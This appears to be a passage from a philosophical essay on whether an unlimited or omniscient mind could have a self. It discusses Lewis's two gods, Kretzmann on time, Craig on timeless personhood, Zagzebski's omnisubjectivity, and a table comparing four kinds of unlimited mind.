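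The gods already know every fact of this kind, so either god could work out which one he was if he noticed anything in his own experience that the other's lacked, such as a chill in his fingers. They can stay ignorant only if they notice no such difference. Lewis suggests in passing that they may have "an equally perfect view of every part of their world", and so can't identify the perspectives from which they view it.

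Even so, each god is someone. He knows that he is one of the two gods and can wonder which. The example shows that a subject can know every fact without knowing which subject it is, but not that such a being lacks a point of view.

Patrick Grim used Perry's example to argue that nobody can be omniscient, because only Perry can know what he knew when he thought "I am making a mess". Torre, in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, replies that on Lewis's theory there is a sense in which someone else can know it too. Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, thinks that God's knowledge would be complete without this knowledge. God would know that John Perry was making a mess, and would lack only the belief "I am making a mess", which would be false if God held it. That seems right, and it means that an omniscient being, like everyone else, can truly think "I" only about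 itself.

### Knowing what time it is

In 1966 Norman Kretzmann argued that an omniscient being would have to change. Gel and Flynn (2025), in *Revisiting Kretzmann's Argument that an Immutable God Can't Know Mutable Reality*, set out his argument, which in slightly shortened form is:

1. A perfect being never changes.
2. It also knows everything.
3. Anyone who knows everything knows, at every moment, what the time is.
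4. Keeping track of the time involves changing, because one first believes that it is 8:15 and then believes that it is 8:16.
5. So there is no perfect being.

Some theists give up the first premise and accept that God changes. Others deny that there is a changing "now" to keep track of. On this tenseless theory of time, a being that knows the date and order of every event knows everything about time. The philosopher William Lane Craig notes that most defenders of a timeless God don't want to depend on this theory.

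Keller's answer to Grim also applies here. A professor who knows that a meeting is at 10 a.m. on October 1, 2024, but not that it is starting now, may miss it. A timeless being has no meeting to miss, so Keller thinks its knowledge isn't incomplete in any intuitive sense. In *Omniscience and Eternity*, Kvanvig (2001) also argues that an eternal God can be omniscient. He replies to Craig's objection that he hasn't adequately explained words like "now".

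Gel and Flynn suggest that God's beliefs could change without any change inside God, because their content could depend on the world outside God. Suppose Enric knows that there is a cup of coffee in his kitchen, and his daughter pours it away. He no longer knows that there is coffee there, because it is no longer true, but nothing in him has changed. Gel and Flynn report that Kretzmann later rejected his own argument in *Eternity*, a 1981 paper with Eleonore Stump.

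The coffee example is less helpful than it looks, because Enric doesn't know that the coffee is gone. A being that keeps track of the time has to be aware when 8:15 becomes 8:16, and it is hard to see how its awareness could change without any change within it. Gel and Flynn could reply that God's way of knowing is radically different from ours, but then the example doesn't help us understand it.

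Even if Kretzmann's argument succeeds, it shows only that an all-knowing being must change, not that it must forget. At 8:16 the being stops believing that it is 8:15, but it can remember that it was 8:15 a minute ago, so it has updated a belief without losing any information. It also has something like a point of view in time, since it treats one moment as the present, which it must do to act at the right moment.

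### Whether a person must remember, anticipate and deliberate

If an omniscient being doesn't change, it may not be a person. Craig (1998), in *Divine Timelessness and Personhood*, quotes a 1963 argument for this by Robert Coburn. Coburn thought that a person must have at least some of a set of capacities that includes remembering the past, looking forward to the future, deliberating, making decisions and acting on intentions. He argued that only a being in time can do these things, since remembering requires a past, for example, and deliberating takes a while. He concluded that a timeless being couldn't be a person.

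Craig replies that the activities Coburn listed, such as remembering and deliberating, are common among persons but not essential to being one. A timeless being has no past to remember and no future to anticipate, so doing neither isn't a defect. He says that even people who lose all their memories within seconds are still persons, though they are far from healthy. An omniscient being wouldn't deliberate even if it existed in time, because it would already know the answer. Craig adds that a timeless being might have been able to exist in time, in which case it has the capacity for these activities even if it never uses it.

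Craig agrees that God must have intentions, but he argues that these needn't concern the future. A man dangling from a cliff intends to hold on as tightly as he can, and a sunbather wants the relaxation she already feels. These examples show that people can intend or want something in the present, but not that a timeless being could intend anything, because holding on to a cliff still takes time.

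Craig also says it would be bizarre to conclude that omniscience is incompatible with being a person, but that won't persuade someone who already suspects that an unlimited mind couldn't be one. His better argument is that a being that is rational, self-conscious and able to will things and relate to others has everything we mean by "person". The remaining dispute is whether anything could have those features outside time.

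A being *in* time with a perfect memory would have every capacity on Coburn's list. It could remember, look forward to things and decide what to do about them. If it were invited to a party on Saturday, it would recall every party it had ever attended, but it would still have to decide whether to go to this one. Knowing the whole future may threaten deliberation, because the being would already know its own decision and have nothing left to deliberate about.

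Perfect memory doesn't erase the difference between past and present. In *On the Argument for Divine Timelessness From the Incompleteness of Temporal Life*, Craig describes Brian Leftow's point that even a complete memory doesn't bring back the past. Someone who remembered every minute they had spent with a friend who died would still miss the friend.

### Knowing what it is like to be everyone

A mind that knows every fact and remembers every event may still not know what other people's experiences are like. In *Omnisubjectivity*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who learns every physical fact while confined to a black-and-white room, then leaves and sees color. An omniscient being must be able to tell Mary's experience before she leaves from her experience afterwards, and Zagzebski thinks it can do so only if it knows what both are like for Mary.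 She concludes that such a being must be omnisubjective, meaning it perfectly grasps every conscious state of every creature from that creature's first-person perspective.

Zagzebski models omnisubjectivity on empathy. Suppose your friend's mother has died, and the two of them had a difficult relationship. To empathize, you imagine being your friend, with her history, and you come to feel something like her mixture of grief, anger and guilt. You also remain aware that you feel it on her behalf. Zagzebski calls this a dual perspective. An omnisubjective being would have the same relation to every conscious state anyone has, but it would copy each one perfectly, in both quality and strength.

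She suggests that a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, while a copy of a judgment isn't a judgment. The being could therefore copy Perry's thought "I am making a mess" in full without believing that it was itself making a mess.

On this model, the being keeps its own perspective only because it marks the copied states as copies. Keller shows that if one creature truly thinks "I am in pain" and another truly thinks "I am not in pain", a being that accepted both thoughts as its own would contradict itself. He argues that taking up every perspective is trivial if it only means understanding each one, and seems impossible if it means occupying each one. But he allows that God might know what every experience is like without having it. People who have seen only a red cube and a blue sphere can imagine a red sphere, and God's power to imagine new experiences in this way might be unlimited.

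Marking states as copies involves selection under the minimal definition used throughout. Only the being's own judgments determine what it believes, so they have priority over the copied ones in that respect. This resembles siloing, except that the being never loses access to anything. The marking also doesn't require the being's own states to be more vivid than the copies.

Green (2025), in *Omnisubjectivity and Transformative Experience*, discusses two kinds of experience that an unlimited mind may be unable to copy perfectly. Zagzebski herself raised the first, a despair so deep that the person is aware of nothing else. A being that empathizes with that person is also aware of itself and everyone else, so despair never fills its whole mind. She answers that people can sometimes imagine what it would be like for a feeling to fill the whole mind. Green adds the experience of something new.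 When Mary sees red for the first time, part of her experience is finding out what red is like. A being that has always known what red is like can only imagine making that discovery.

Green thinks God could know about these experiences from the outside, by perceiving Mary's mind directly and recognizing in it some aspect of God's own being. Whether or not this works, his examples support a modest version of the idea that minds need limits, which is that some experiences seem to require being unaware of other things. Nora's experience of the party includes her friend's voice and the hum of the fridge, but nothing from the next street. A being that had this experience together with a million others wouldn't have it quite as she does. This shows only that a limitless mind would miss some kinds of experience, not that it would have none.

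Zagzebski has since moved away from the idea of copies. In *Divine Consciousness of Human Consciousness* (2025), she argues that when Mary sees red, Mary herself is part of the experience, so nobody can grasp it fully by having a similar one. Robert Adams proposed that God is a second subject of each person's experiences. Zagzebski objects that two separate subjects can't share an experience if one of them is part of it. She suggests that God and the creature are a single joint subject, so it would be accurate to say that *we* feel Mary's surprise. She compares this to Max Scheler's description of two parents who share one grief at their child's funeral. She considers the view defensible but doesn't yet endorse it.

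On this view, God is joint subject with Cain when Cain hates Abel, and with Eve when she loves Abel. God also loves Abel as a single subject, and this unshared state keeps God from being merely the sum of everyone's experiences. In *Divine Subjectivity and Intersubjectivity*, Zagzebski (2023) argued that only a being with subjectivity can be omnisubjective, and that persons are unique because of their subjective states. So on both her empathy model and her newer one, an omnisubjective being needs some states that belong to it alone.

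### Four unlimited minds

An unlimited mind could take at least four forms. The table lists which kinds of self each could have, and according to whom.

| The mind | A point of view | Being the same person over time | A life story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stores everything but recalls selectively | Yes, for Watzl and Jennings | Yes, for Locke and Parfit, and for animalists if it is an organism | Yes, for Ricoeur, Schechtman and Dennett |
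| Has everything in awareness, with differences of weight | Yes, for Watzl. No, for Ganeri, if experience requires excluding distractions | As above | Yes, if it picks out some events |
| Has everything in awareness, with equal weight | For Watzl, only if it could weight things differently. Yes, if a point of view consists in caring and it cares about something | As above | Not one that it tells itself, though Dennett lets observers supply one |
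| Holds every perspective at once | Yes, for Zagzebski. For Keller, this seems impossible if it means occupying them all | Locke's test would make it everybody, unless memories must have the right cause | Only if it can tell which life is its own |

The first mind is the most like a person. It resembles TL, the French girl who looks through her binders when she wants a memory, except that its binders are never missing a page. Anyone who denies that it has a lasting self has to explain why it would need to erase a memory rather than leave it in the binder. Nietzsche, James and the narrative theorists give reasons for not having everything in mind at once, which this mind doesn't do anyway.

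The second mind never filters anything out. Locke's angels, who see all their past knowledge as if in one picture, could be like this, since a picture can have a foreground. Theorists who think consciousness requires a bottleneck would deny, as Ganeri does, that this mind has experience. Jennings ties the self to conflicts between interests, which arise because a body has limits. If this mind has a body that can be in only one place, it will still have to choose between two invitations for the same evening, no matter how much it is aware of. On Watzl's account of a point of view, this mind is a clear example of someone who neither filters nor forgets.

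The third mind is the hardest to judge. Lewis's gods may be examples, if their equally perfect view of everything also gives everything equal weight. Each god lives on a particular mountain, so he has a point of view if that only requires a location, even though he can't tell which location is his. On Watzl's account, whether he has a point of view depends on whether he could ever attend to one thing more than another. If he couldn't, because nothing could ever interest him, Jennings and Kevin Mitchell would say that he isn't a subject. But the gods throw things, and the argument about selection for action suggests that a god who throws a thunderbolt has to use some of what he knows, rather than all of it, to guide his aim. At least while he acts, he can't give everything he knows equal weight in deciding what to do, even if it all remains equally prominent in his experience.

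Whether the fourth mind is someone depends on what it has besides other people's perspectives. If it has judgments, feelings or interests of its own, it can be one more subject who also knows what it is like to be the others. It could work out which life was its own from the same clues as the being that quasi-remembers everyone's past. If it has nothing of its own, Zagzebski's reasons for treating it as a separate person no longer apply. There would be Nora's point of view, her friend's and everybody else's, but no further subject who had them all.

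There might instead be only one subject. Zagzebski mentions Paul Draper's theory that exactly one mind, God's, is the subject of all experience, and those who see the brain as a filter propose a wider awareness that could be similar. Such a mind would certainly be someone. But Nora and her friend would then be the same subject, even though neither can remember what the other saw at the party. What we call two people would be two sets of experiences within one mind.
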